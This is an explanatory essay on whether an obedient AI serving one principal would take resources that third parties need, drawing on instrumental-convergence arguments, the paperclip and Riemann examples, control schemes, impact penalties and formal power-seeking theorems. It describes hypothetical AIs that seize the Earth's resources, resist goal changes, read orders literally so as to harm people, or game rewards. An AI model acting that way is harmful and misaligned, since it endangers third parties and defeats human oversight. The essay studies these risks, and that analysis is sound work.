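# Would an advanced AI under human control acquire resources in ways that harm other people?

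## The question, the terms and the argument in premises

Agents with very different aims often need the same means. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI call this idea instrumental convergence, and they have mostly applied it to machines that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. It also applies to an AI that faithfully serves one person. More energy, land, materials and computing power tend to help people achieve their aims, so the AI would have a reason to acquire them. Whether it would do so in ways that harm other people is an open question, and the answer depends as much on economics, law and human motives as on the AI's design.

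Suppose the owner of a large company tells a very capable AI to make the company as large as possible. The AI obeys, deceives nobody, and would stop if the owner told it to. A larger company needs more data centres, which need more power stations, which need copper, steel, cooling water and land. So the AI buys so much electricity that some households on the same grid can no longer afford theirs. It buys farmland, and the tenants have to leave. One of its plants pollutes a river that a town drinks from, and people die. Every step made the company larger, and the owner had neither asked for these harms nor ruled them out.

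The owner in this example is the principal, meaning the person or group whose instructions or interests the AI serves. The online essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* also uses the word for the human in charge. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The households, the tenants and the town are third parties, which means anyone other than the principal. A human-controlled AI is one that does what its principal wants and that the principal can redirect or stop.

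Nobody can yet guarantee that kind of control, but it is still worth assuming, partly because developers may well try to build it. Another online essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, predicts that the first AGIs will take orders, because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's, and because obedience looks easier to engineer than good values. If that is right, what an obedient AI does to bystanders matters even if engineers solve every problem of control.

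A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. A large company may be a final goal for the owner, or an instrumental goal if the owner wants it for status or to leave a fortune to the grandchildren. An electrical substation is almost always an instrumental goal. Resources are the compute, energy, raw materials, land and other space that projects use up or occupy, and the money that buys them.

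### Why so many goals call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", including a tendency to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He reasoned that having more of them helps with almost any goal, and that most goals give an agent no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

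Omohundro's standard example was a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave it the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Since its goal contains no penalty for crime, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as the ways of getting resources that other people already hold.

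Much of this picture does not apply to a human-controlled AI, which by definition does not fight being unplugged or resist changes to its goal, as Omohundro's robot does. The step from having a goal to seeking resources still applies, because it does not matter whose goal it is. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces that step to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. Omohundro added that the same logic covers companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. It therefore applies to a company that owns an obedient AI.

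The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the instrumental convergence thesis in the form later writers usually cite, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of getting what it finally wants "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such a goal. Much of the later philosophical debate concerns whether the usefulness of resources, in this sense, means that agents will actually pursue them.

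*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, makes a comparison with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, an AI can buy copper for its principal without having an urge to acquire copper.

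Bostrom thought that in many cases an agent's demand for resources would have no natural limit. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including faster and longer computation, new lives, backup systems and stronger defences. Even an agent with a small, finite task might keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had finished, so long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. A principal who can tell the machine to stop can prevent this rechecking, at least for tasks the principal regards as finished. Bostrom made exceptions for agents that cannot easily gather and use resources, and for agents whose equally powerful rivals have already taken what was within reach. Such agents may gain too little from expansion to justify it.

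More resources can also help with a goal in principle even when achieving it takes rather few in practice. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once suggested that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026 and did not require such a takeover.

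Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence would therefore not by itself make an AI kinder to third parties than its principal is.

### Three harms, none of which needs malice

The company's expansion hurt people in three ways, some much more serious than others. Crowding out makes resources too expensive or too scarce for third parties to live on, without anyone ordering that they be harmed. This happened to the households that lost their electricity. Displacement moves people off land, or away from other resources, that someone wants for another use, as happened to the tenants. Removal means killing people, deliberately or as a by-product, while using the resources they live on. The deaths in the town were a by-product, but they would have been deliberate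 if the principal had ordered the killing of townspeople who stood in the way of the plant.

These categories can overlap. A family that cannot afford food may starve or leave its land even if nobody attacks or evicts it. The distinction still matters because a principal who would never order a killing might not think about electricity prices.

None of the three requires a wish to hurt anyone. *If Anyone Builds It* says of an AI with strange goals of its own, "The issue is not malice, but indifference," and this applies equally well to a human principal. Indifference here means placing no value, positive or negative, on what happens to someone or somewhere. Some people might also want others dead for its own sake, for example out of hatred for an ethnic group. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a related danger, in which vicious people order their AI to attack first.

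One way to distinguish indifference from hatred is to imagine that the third parties could move somewhere equally good without the principal giving anything up. An indifferent principal would not object, but one who hated them would, because that principal does not want them to survive. So reducing what a principal must give up to leave people unharmed can remove an indifferent principal's reason for harming them, but it does not address hatred.

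### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for expecting harm from an obedient AI has five premises:

1. The principal has goals that more resources would serve.
2. An AI faithful to the principal therefore has an instrumental reason to get those resources.
3. The AI is able to get far more of them than the principal could before.
4. Some of these resources are ones that third parties live on.
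5. Neither the principal's concern for others, nor prices, law or resistance, outweighs the gain from taking them.

So the AI, on the principal's behalf, crowds out, displaces or removes third parties.

The conclusion covers harms ranging from higher electricity bills to mass killing, and premise 5 is much easier to satisfy for the milder ones. A modest profit may be enough to outweigh an owner's faint concern about strangers' electricity bills. For mass killing, the gain would have to be far larger, or concern, law and resistance would have to be far weaker. Proof that AI-run companies raise electricity prices would therefore support only the mildest form of the conclusion.

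Premise 3, about what the AI is able to get, is an assumption that present systems do not satisfy, though they have moved towards it quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model. Freelance work is mostly done at a desk and is a long way from running mines and power stations without people, so the figure is evidence of the pace of change more than of industrial power. The other four premises are in dispute even if we assume very capable AI.

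Premise 1 seems nearly a truism, since people almost always have some use for more resources. Bostrom observed that they keep accumulating far beyond their biological needs, for comfort, status and sometimes altruistic projects. But their wants may level off, and an owner who already has everything money can buy gains little from another power station. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, considers the hope that selfish wants "saturate", so that people use their remaining resources mainly out of concern for people in general. He calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs evidence. Even if it is true, premise 1 holds, because curing diseases or settling other planets also takes resources. The hypothesis would instead affect premise 5, since a principal with those broader aims would be more likely to count harm to third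 parties against an action.

Some philosophers doubt the general principle behind premise 2. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would favour, and does not find that power-seeking is among them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may predict little unless one knows what the agent wants or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An obedient AI partly avoids this difficulty because its principal's goals are often known, and a goal such as "make my company as large as possible" clearly calls for resources.

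A faithful AI would follow what its principal means, which is usually narrower than the literal words. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes a machine that learns what people tend to mean by what they say. Such a machine would understand that an owner who asks for growth is not asking for bank robberies. The instruction comes with unspoken side constraints, or limits on how the AI may pursue the goal. It is much less clear that the owner also means the AI to avoid raising the price of land for strangers, because ordinary businesses do that every day without anyone thinking they have misunderstood their shareholders.

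People occupy a very small part of the universe, which weakens premise 4. Most resources are in space, as Omohundro noted. Bostrom expected the cost of reaching them to fall radically once someone could build a self-reproducing probe, because a single successful launch could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. A patient principal might then leave the Earth's farmland alone. But these points concern the long run, and an industry that starts on Earth would first use the ore, water and land nearby. Omohundro also pointed out that an agent does better by acquiring resources sooner, since it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. The strength of premise 4 therefore depends on how long the industry relies on the Earth's resources and how much of the planet it needs during that time.

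The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also where a human principal differs most from a chess robot. Carlsmith asks whether the reasoning that makes alien AI values look so dangerous would also make most human values look dangerous, which are often selfish or partial to family and community. He does not conclude that it would. He thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals, including by not killing everyone.

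Law may still restrain people who lack concern for others. Omohundro cites estimates that sociopaths make up about 4% of the population and 20% of prisoners, yet laws and their enforcement usually keep them from causing harm. But those laws deal with people who are no stronger than the police. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for danger from disobedient AI relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world easily. Without that assumption, the AI faces more complicated trade-offs. So does a human principal whose rivals, whether companies or governments, have AI of similar strength, because a principal who takes what others live on may then lose more than it gains. A principal with a large enough lead would have much less to fear from those rivals.

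## The paperclip maximiser compared with an AI that obeys a person

The paperclip maximiser, the best-known example of an AI that takes everything, obeys no one. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described how well-meaning programmers could mistakenly give a superintelligence the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist anyone who tried to change its goal.

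The version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more ordinary beginning. Someone designs an AI to manage production in a factory and gives it the final goal of maximising the number of paperclips. The ending is the same. To get from the factory to that ending, Bostrom needs four things to be true:

1. The goal is unbounded, so one more paperclip is always worth something.
2. The machine has no other values that could outweigh paperclips.
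3. It has great ability, enough to get its way against everyone else.
4. It can convert the matter that people live on, and are made of, into paperclips or the factories that make them.

Most people would survive if any of these conditions were missing. People would switch off a machine without great ability, and a machine that cared a lot about human lives would leave people the Earth and make its paperclips elsewhere. But a faint concern for people might not be enough, because an unbounded goal can outweigh it once the possible gains are large. Thorstad (2026) calls this "rapid swamping" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and doubts anyone has shown that developers will build machines with such lopsided values.

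### The machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis

In Minsky's example, a machine might take over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis instead of to make paperclips. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how regularly the prime numbers occur. Minsky's suggestion is known mainly second-hand, through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the scenario, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him.

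In Bostrom's more extreme 2014 retelling, the machine turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom pointed out that the proof they asked for is harmless. It takes up almost no room, and all the damage comes from the equipment built to find it. This makes the example more useful than paperclips for thinking about obedient AI, because many people will ask an AI for harmless things that are hard to produce.

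In August 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude this task, asking it to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result, raising from 41.6% to 67.2% the share of the function's relevant zeros known to lie where the hypothesis predicts. It then offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof he found with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result he built on, to 16 November.

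Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how much computing the proof took. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that Alpöge used internal Claude models. As of 20 November he had not disclosed the computing behind them, according to *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis…* (Grey Enlightenment, 2026). The pseudonymous blogger had recently spent about $1,300 on AI subscriptions to work on a smaller problem, and guessed that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost at least $1.3 million at the same prices. Even if this outsider's guess is too low by another factor of 1,000, the total would be $1.3 billion, less than the cost of some single data centres.

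The hypothesis needed far less than a planet's worth of computers. That undermines the example as a picture of what hard intellectual work requires. It does much less to undermine Minsky's and Bostrom's underlying reasoning that a machine with no other values would take more computers whenever they might help. Claude was in no position to take over the world's industry, and it was working with a mathematician at a company that had many other uses for its computers. The August attempt is slightly more informative because Claude failed, which is when more computing would have been most useful to it, and the attempt ended with a paper and a request for review.

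The proof does bear on how soon machines might become highly capable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test of success, including the improvement of AI itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but suggests that the skill may instead not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Running mines and power stations depends on much that is hard to test on a computer, so if the skill is limited in this way, AI could take longer to become able to acquire resources.

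### One order under four kinds of control

Now suppose the paperclip factory has an owner who controls the AI. The owner tells it, "Make as many paperclips as you can." A nearby village sits on a large deposit of iron ore and draws its electricity from the same line as the factory. The AI can build mines and factories very quickly. What happens to the village depends on what "control" means.

**The AI follows the letter of the order.** It keeps making paperclips until it runs out of matter or the owner tells it to stop. This is a real improvement on Bostrom's machine, which would resist that command. But the goal is still unbounded, and the order includes nothing about the village. The villagers depend on the owner noticing the harm in time and caring enough to stop the AI.

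In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell illustrated this kind of reading by imagining a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it reads the whole biomedical literature and comes up with millions of untested compounds, and within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Simple systems have already made this type of mistake. In one of Thorstad's examples, designers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

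Thorstad replies that such failures are easy to imagine when designers must write a goal as a simple formula, but that a superintelligent system need not understand instructions so crudely. Language models already recognise unstated limits. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It answered no, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering.

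One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has money and tools. An older objection, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is that a machine might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant and still not care, because its goal is what they wrote. That objection applies to the disobedient AI that Thorstad was writing about, but not to a human-controlled AI, which by definition wants to do what its principal wants. So if Thorstad is right about how well AI understands instructions, there is little reason to worry that a human-controlled AI will read them wildly literally.

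**The AI follows what the owner meant.** The owner presumably wants paperclips to sell, and the world buys a limited number each year. Once the AI has met that demand, the owner has no use for another billion, so the goal has a limit even though the instruction didn't include one. The owner also did not mean "kill the villagers for their ore", just as Russell's researcher did not mean "give everyone tumours".

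As with land prices, the milder harms are harder to rule out. The owner may never have thought about outbidding the village for electricity, so the AI could not find an intention about it in the order. It could ask the owner, which would make the owner's attention important, or guess what the owner would have said, in which case the owner's values would matter.

An AI that shares its owner's values might help the village a great deal if the owner cares about the neighbours. It would look after them without being told to and notice harms the owner would have missed. But if the owner is indifferent to the neighbours, the AI would be equally indifferent and far more capable than the owner.

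An AI that shares its owner's values can also be more dangerous than one that follows instructions, because its goal may again be unbounded, like the paperclip maximiser's. People want a limited number of paperclips, but the owner wanted them for the profit, and may want the profit to build the richest family in history. Making paperclips is a poor way to pursue that ambition, so an AI that shares it could switch to acquiring energy or land. The owner could still redirect the AI, but would have little reason to, since it would be doing what the owner wants.

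**The owner can veto each plan.** In 2014, Bostrom discussed a version of this that he called a genie with a preview, which predicts the important results of a command and asks for confirmation before carrying it out. If the AI proposes to dig up the village, a decent owner refuses. The veto protects the village against any harm that the owner both sees and objects to.

A large industrial project involves thousands of decisions, too many for the owner to study. The AI has to summarise them, and even an honest summary leaves out things that the AI expects the owner not to care about. A rise in the village's electricity bills might get one line on page 40, or be left out. The owner could ask for more detail, but that would slow the project down. Only the owner can veto the AI's decisions, even when they affect the villagers.

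Under the first kind of control, most of Bostrom's example still applies, except that the machine doesn't resist being stopped. The other kinds remove the example's initial mistake, which is that the machine pursues something nobody wanted. Under all of them, the AI is still highly capable and could still convert the resources other people live on to other uses. Whether the goal has a limit, and whether other values restrain it, now depends on the owner.

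### Whether an order can have a limit

Even if the owner ordered exactly one million paperclips, an AI with no other values might never stop. It could fall into the endless rechecking that Bostrom described, because it can never be completely certain that it has finished.

Suppose the machine values making a million paperclips at 1 and everything else at 0. If it is 99.9999% sure that it has made them, another count, or a larger computer to do the counting, might remove some of the remaining doubt. The gain is tiny, but the machine places no value on the land and lives lost, so counting again is the better choice. A machine that gave even modest weight to other uses of the land would soon stop.

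The way people checked the Riemann proof shows how they handle the same problem. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. After about a day, the communities declared "full confidence".

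Williams notes that the proof could now be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That settles the matter for any practical purpose. Bostrom's machine would keep building more computers to rule out that last possibility. The mathematicians had other things to do, as a human principal usually does, so an AI that follows the principal's meaning would stop at about the point where the principal would have lost interest.

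Researchers have also looked for ways to build limits into the machine, so that safety does not depend on anyone's good sense. The simplest is satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. The owner might ask for a 95% chance of a million paperclips. Bostrom objects that this rule still allows the machine to cover the Earth in factories, because that plan also gives at least a 95% chance. A satisficing machine might choose a modest plan, but only because it happened to find that one first.

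Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) partly solves this problem. Her machine takes the plans that a trusted source, such as human managers, would come up with, ranks them, and picks at random from the best fraction, say the top 1%. This makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the trusted source were choosing. If human managers would choose a disastrous plan once in a million tries, the machine would choose it at most once in 10,000. This protects well against bizarre plans but poorly against harmful plans that people choose often, so the machine would still outbid villages for electricity, as human managers regularly do.

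An impact penalty takes points away from a plan for changing the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed one version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a set of extra goals and estimate how well it could achieve each of them after taking an action, compared with doing nothing. Roughly, the score for an action is:

*score = reward − λ × average change in the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals*

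Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which counts increases in ability as much as decreases. In small simulated worlds, the penalty led agents to avoid irreversible side effects that their reward function did not cover.

Because the penalty covers gains in ability, it discourages the agent from acquiring power and resources, which is what one would want for the village. The main difficulty is that good projects, such as curing cancer, can also have enormous effects. If λ is high enough to prevent every large harm, the AI may do nothing useful, but a low λ may allow a large harm. An owner who wants rapid growth also has a reason to lower λ.

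Side constraints work differently, since they forbid certain acts however much those acts would achieve. The order "Make paperclips, but don't kill anyone" contains one. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to describe individual rights. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, raises the main problem, which is that almost everything carries some risk. If the constraint forbids any chance of killing someone, the AI cannot send out a lorry. If it allows each action a one-in-a-million chance, an AI that takes a million such actions will cause about one death on average, and an AI running a large industry takes a great many actions.

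One could instead set a limit on total risk, as safety regulators often try to do. Somebody then has to decide what the limit is and which harms count towards it. Killing would surely count, but higher electricity prices are a less obvious case.

These proposals were mostly meant for machines whose goals might be wrong. If the AI is obedient, its principal can choose whether to use them. They are valuable to a careful principal because they catch mistakes that neither the principal nor the AI foresaw, but they do little to protect the village if the owner would rather have the ore.

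### Orders as a means to something else

John Wentworth and David Lorell are more optimistic about limits, at least for goals that serve some further goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), where "terminal" means final, they imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person does not mind if the oven melts or the leftover eggs end up on the floor.

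The baker then finds that there is no cocoa and goes out to buy some. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal. Smashing the eggs on the way out would get the cocoa faster, but it would ruin the cake. Instrumental goals therefore carry the unwritten limit that pursuing them must not disrupt the rest of the plan. Wentworth and Lorell extend this to a restaurant kitchen, where many cooks work on different dishes and each has to avoid getting in the others' way. They suggest that an AI might be safer if it treated all of its goals as parts of some larger plan that it should not disrupt.

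An owner who orders an obedient AI to make paperclips wants them as a way to make money, and wants the money for other things. An AI that understood this would not poison the river that the owner's children swim in, or bankrupt the bank that holds the owner's savings. It would also have reason to keep the owner's options open, because it could not be sure what the owner would want next.

But the cooks have to leave room for each other because they work for the same restaurant, which doesn't protect someone next door from the smoke. Similarly, the AI has to leave room for the owner's other goals, and the villagers benefit only as far as those goals involve them. They might be the factory's workers or customers, or the owner might be fond of them. If the owner neither needs nor cares about them, then under Wentworth and Lorell's argument the AI has no reason to spare their electricity.

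A chain of instrumental goals also has to end in a final goal. A baker wants cocoa to make a cake, and wants the cake for its own sake. Once the cake is baked, what the baker does with the oven depends on whether they want anything else.

### A principal who wants without limit

Perfect obedience does not limit an AI's acquisition of resources if the principal's own final goal is unbounded. Few people would want endless paperclips, but some might want to be richer than every rival for ever, to have as many descendants as possible, or to build ever larger monuments to their god. An AI that follows the intended meaning of such an order has no stopping point, because the principal did not intend one. An AI that shares the principal's values has the same ambition. The principal's power to veto the AI's plans makes no difference if the principal approves of them.

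An unselfish goal could also lead an obedient AI to harm people. Some utilitarians believe the best future is the one with the greatest total happiness. A principal who held this view without qualification could ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy minds, and might learn that digital minds produce far more happiness per tonne of matter than humans do. The Earth's present inhabitants would then be using matter that could produce more happiness in another form. Most people who find the theory attractive would refuse to go that far, because they also believe in rights or are attached to the people who already exist.

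Bostrom warned in 2003 that the creators of a superintelligence might decide to build it to serve only them. He listed this risk separately from the paperclip disaster, which programmers set off by mistake. A machine built to serve only its creators would work exactly as they intended, and the rest of humanity would have to rely on the creators having other values strong enough to restrain a goal that always rewards taking more.

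## A formal model of taking resources from a place one does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a simplified world in which one can calculate exactly how strong such restraining values need to be. They wanted to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments into theorems. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and Soares was the institute's executive director. They warn that the mathematics is easy and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The useful part is the list of conditions, which one can check against the case of an obedient AI. Thorstad notes that most other theorems about power-seeking build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

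### Regions, resources and scores

In the model, the universe consists of *n* regions. One region might be a village and another the land around a factory. At each time step, each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*, and the agent picks an action in each region. A fixed rule determines a region's next state from its current state and the action taken there. Nothing that happens in one region directly changes the state of another.

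Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. At each step, the agent can divide a pool of resources among the regions. What it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there, and another rule determines what it gets back. The pool for the next step is what it got back plus what it kept in reserve. Resources can be energy or iron, but also technology, since owning a machine makes new actions possible.

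A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if it obeys all these rules. The agent looks only at the final state of the universe and adds up a separate score for each region:

*U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)*

It then carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total. If several strategies tie, the model leaves open which one it picks.

In the theorems, the agent is indifferent to region *i* if *Uᵢ* is the same for every state the region could be in, so a village full of people scores the same as a quarry. An action is null if it brings no new resources out of a region, and non-null if it brings out something the agent did not put in.

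A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that returns, at every step, whatever the agent put in, and at some step returns something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs nothing put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to build and later return it. Strictly, the panels fit the definition only if a single step is long enough both to build them and to recover the energy. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the rest of the universe if it uses only resources that the other plan is not using at the time.

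### What the theorems prove

Lemma 1 starts from a strategy *b* that takes only null actions in region *i*. Suppose there is a compatible cheap lunch in that region, and let *c* be the strategy that takes the lunch there and follows *b* everywhere else. Then *c* is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region *i*,

*U(c) = U(b)*

The proof compares the two resource pools step by step. Because the lunch returns whatever it borrows, an agent following *c* always holds at least as much as it would have held under *b*. It can therefore take every action in *b* that involves the other regions, so those regions end up in the same states as under *b*. Region *i* may end up in a different state, but that doesn't affect the score.

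By Theorem 1, if an indifferent agent has an optimal strategy that is compatible with a cheap lunch in region *i*, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action there. The proof is short, since either the original strategy already takes such an action or the agent can add the lunch at no loss. Free lunches are compatible with every strategy, so a corollary extends the conclusion to them whatever the agent wants elsewhere. The result is still weak, because the agent loses nothing by taking the village's ore but may gain nothing either, so it might take the ore or leave it.

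Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the tie disappears. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get outside region *i* without drawing anything from it. Suppose a plan *b* for the other regions scores higher, so *U(b) > u*, and a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* supplies the extra resources *b* needs. Then every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent takes a non-null action in region *i*. The region contributes a constant score *k*, so taking the lunch and following *b* gives *U(b) + k*, while a strategy that draws nothing from the region gives at most *u + k*.

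In Theorem 3 the agent may care about the region. Let *Δ* be the gap between the highest and lowest scores the region can have, which is the most that its fate could matter to the agent. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

*U(b) > u + Δ*

then every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action there. In the worst case, the lunch leaves the region in its lowest-scoring state when it could have been in its highest. Even then the agent gains more elsewhere than it loses.

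A non-null action need not hurt anyone. The agent could gain new resources by buying ore from the village at a price the villagers like, or by mining under an empty hill. The danger is that an indifferent agent has no reason to choose a gentle method over a brutal one that yields slightly more. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that moving resources from one region to another is often the right thing to do. He argues that anyone who infers catastrophe from these theorems must also show that the agent is likely to find it worthwhile to take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently.

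### A village and a factory

We can treat the village on the iron ore and the factory as two separate regions. The agent starts with 1 unit of resources. Harvesting the ore, which means digging up the houses, uses 1 unit and yields 3. Each unit that ends up in the factory is worth 1 point, so the agent scores 1 if it leaves the village alone and 3 if it digs first. Here *u* is 1 and *U(b)* is 3, so by Theorem 2 an indifferent agent digs.

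Now let an intact village be worth *v* points to the agent, and a dug-up village nothing.

| Value of the intact village (*v*) | Score for leaving it alone | Score for digging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Dig |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Dig |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Leave |

The agent stops digging once *v* reaches 2, the net gain from digging. More generally, it digs whenever *yield − cost > v*, so an agent that cares about the village will still destroy it if the net gain is large enough.

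The threshold depends on the agent's opportunities as well as its values. If better machines raise the yield from 3 to 30, the threshold rises from 2 to 29, and a value of 3 is no longer enough to protect the village. But the threshold falls if extra resources matter less to an agent that already has plenty. Suppose the factory's score is the square root of the units put into it. An agent that starts with 1 unit then gains about 0.73 points by digging, while one that starts with 100 units gains only about 0.10. If the factory can use only 1 unit, the gain is zero, so Theorem 2 no longer applies and any positive value, however small, is enough to save the village.

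### A toy universe where caring is not enough

In the example, the agent either left the village alone or dug it up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a "Bit Universe", in which an agent may interfere with the human region even if it values that region highly. Each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks it as used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the sum over all regions of the number of 1s in the region times the region's weight.

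Suppose humans live in region *h*, which has weight zero, and the other regions all have positive weights and start with at least *m* zeros between them. Then every optimal strategy burns all of the cells in *h*, or all but one. If the agent left two cells in *h* unburned, it could have scored higher. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two cells and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned some cells there, because *h* had not supplied enough energy to change all the zeros. It could have spared one of those cells by burning a cell in *h* instead, and used the second cell in *h* to make sure the spared one ended as a 1.

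Giving *h* a positive weight changes the outcome but doesn't necessarily help the residents. The agent never leaves two 0s in *h*, since it could burn one to turn the other into a 1. Suppose the residents have four cells, set to 0110, and want them left that way. An agent that values the region highly might use outside energy to turn them into 1111, or turn them into X111 if it has to get the energy from the region itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this sort of result in the real world because human preferences are complicated and, they assume, independent of the agent's.

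A higher weight does not always protect a region better, either. For example, suppose there are three regions of one cell each, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The cell with weight 1 holds a 1, and the other two hold 0s. The agent wants to turn the cell with weight 3 into a 1. If it burns the cell with weight 1, it ends with 3 points. If it burns the cell with weight 2, it ends with 4, because that cell was a 0 and contributed nothing. So the agent burns the cell with weight 2, even though it values that region more than the one with weight 1.

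### Putting a person's values into the model

The proofs hold wherever the scores come from, so the scores can be a person's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell describes machines built this way. In his "assistance game", the robot's job is to maximise the human's payoff, and it has no interests of its own. When the model uses the principal's scores, Theorem 2 concerns a principal who is indifferent to the region where third parties live. If a cheap lunch there would supply resources that help with something the principal wants, every strategy that scores best by the principal's standards takes resources from that region.

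A veto does not help the village either, since an indifferent principal would only lower their own score by using it. Obedience does change the source of *v*. An obedient AI places the same value on the village as its principal does, while a disobedient AI places whatever value on it training happened to produce.

Thorstad objects to the original model because people design the agent and choose its weights, so one would expect them to give the human region a large weight. That seems right for the part of the world where the principal lives. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares put all of humanity in one region, and a model with a principal needs at least two human regions, one for the principal's home and one for everybody else's. The model does not determine how much weight the principal would give the second region.

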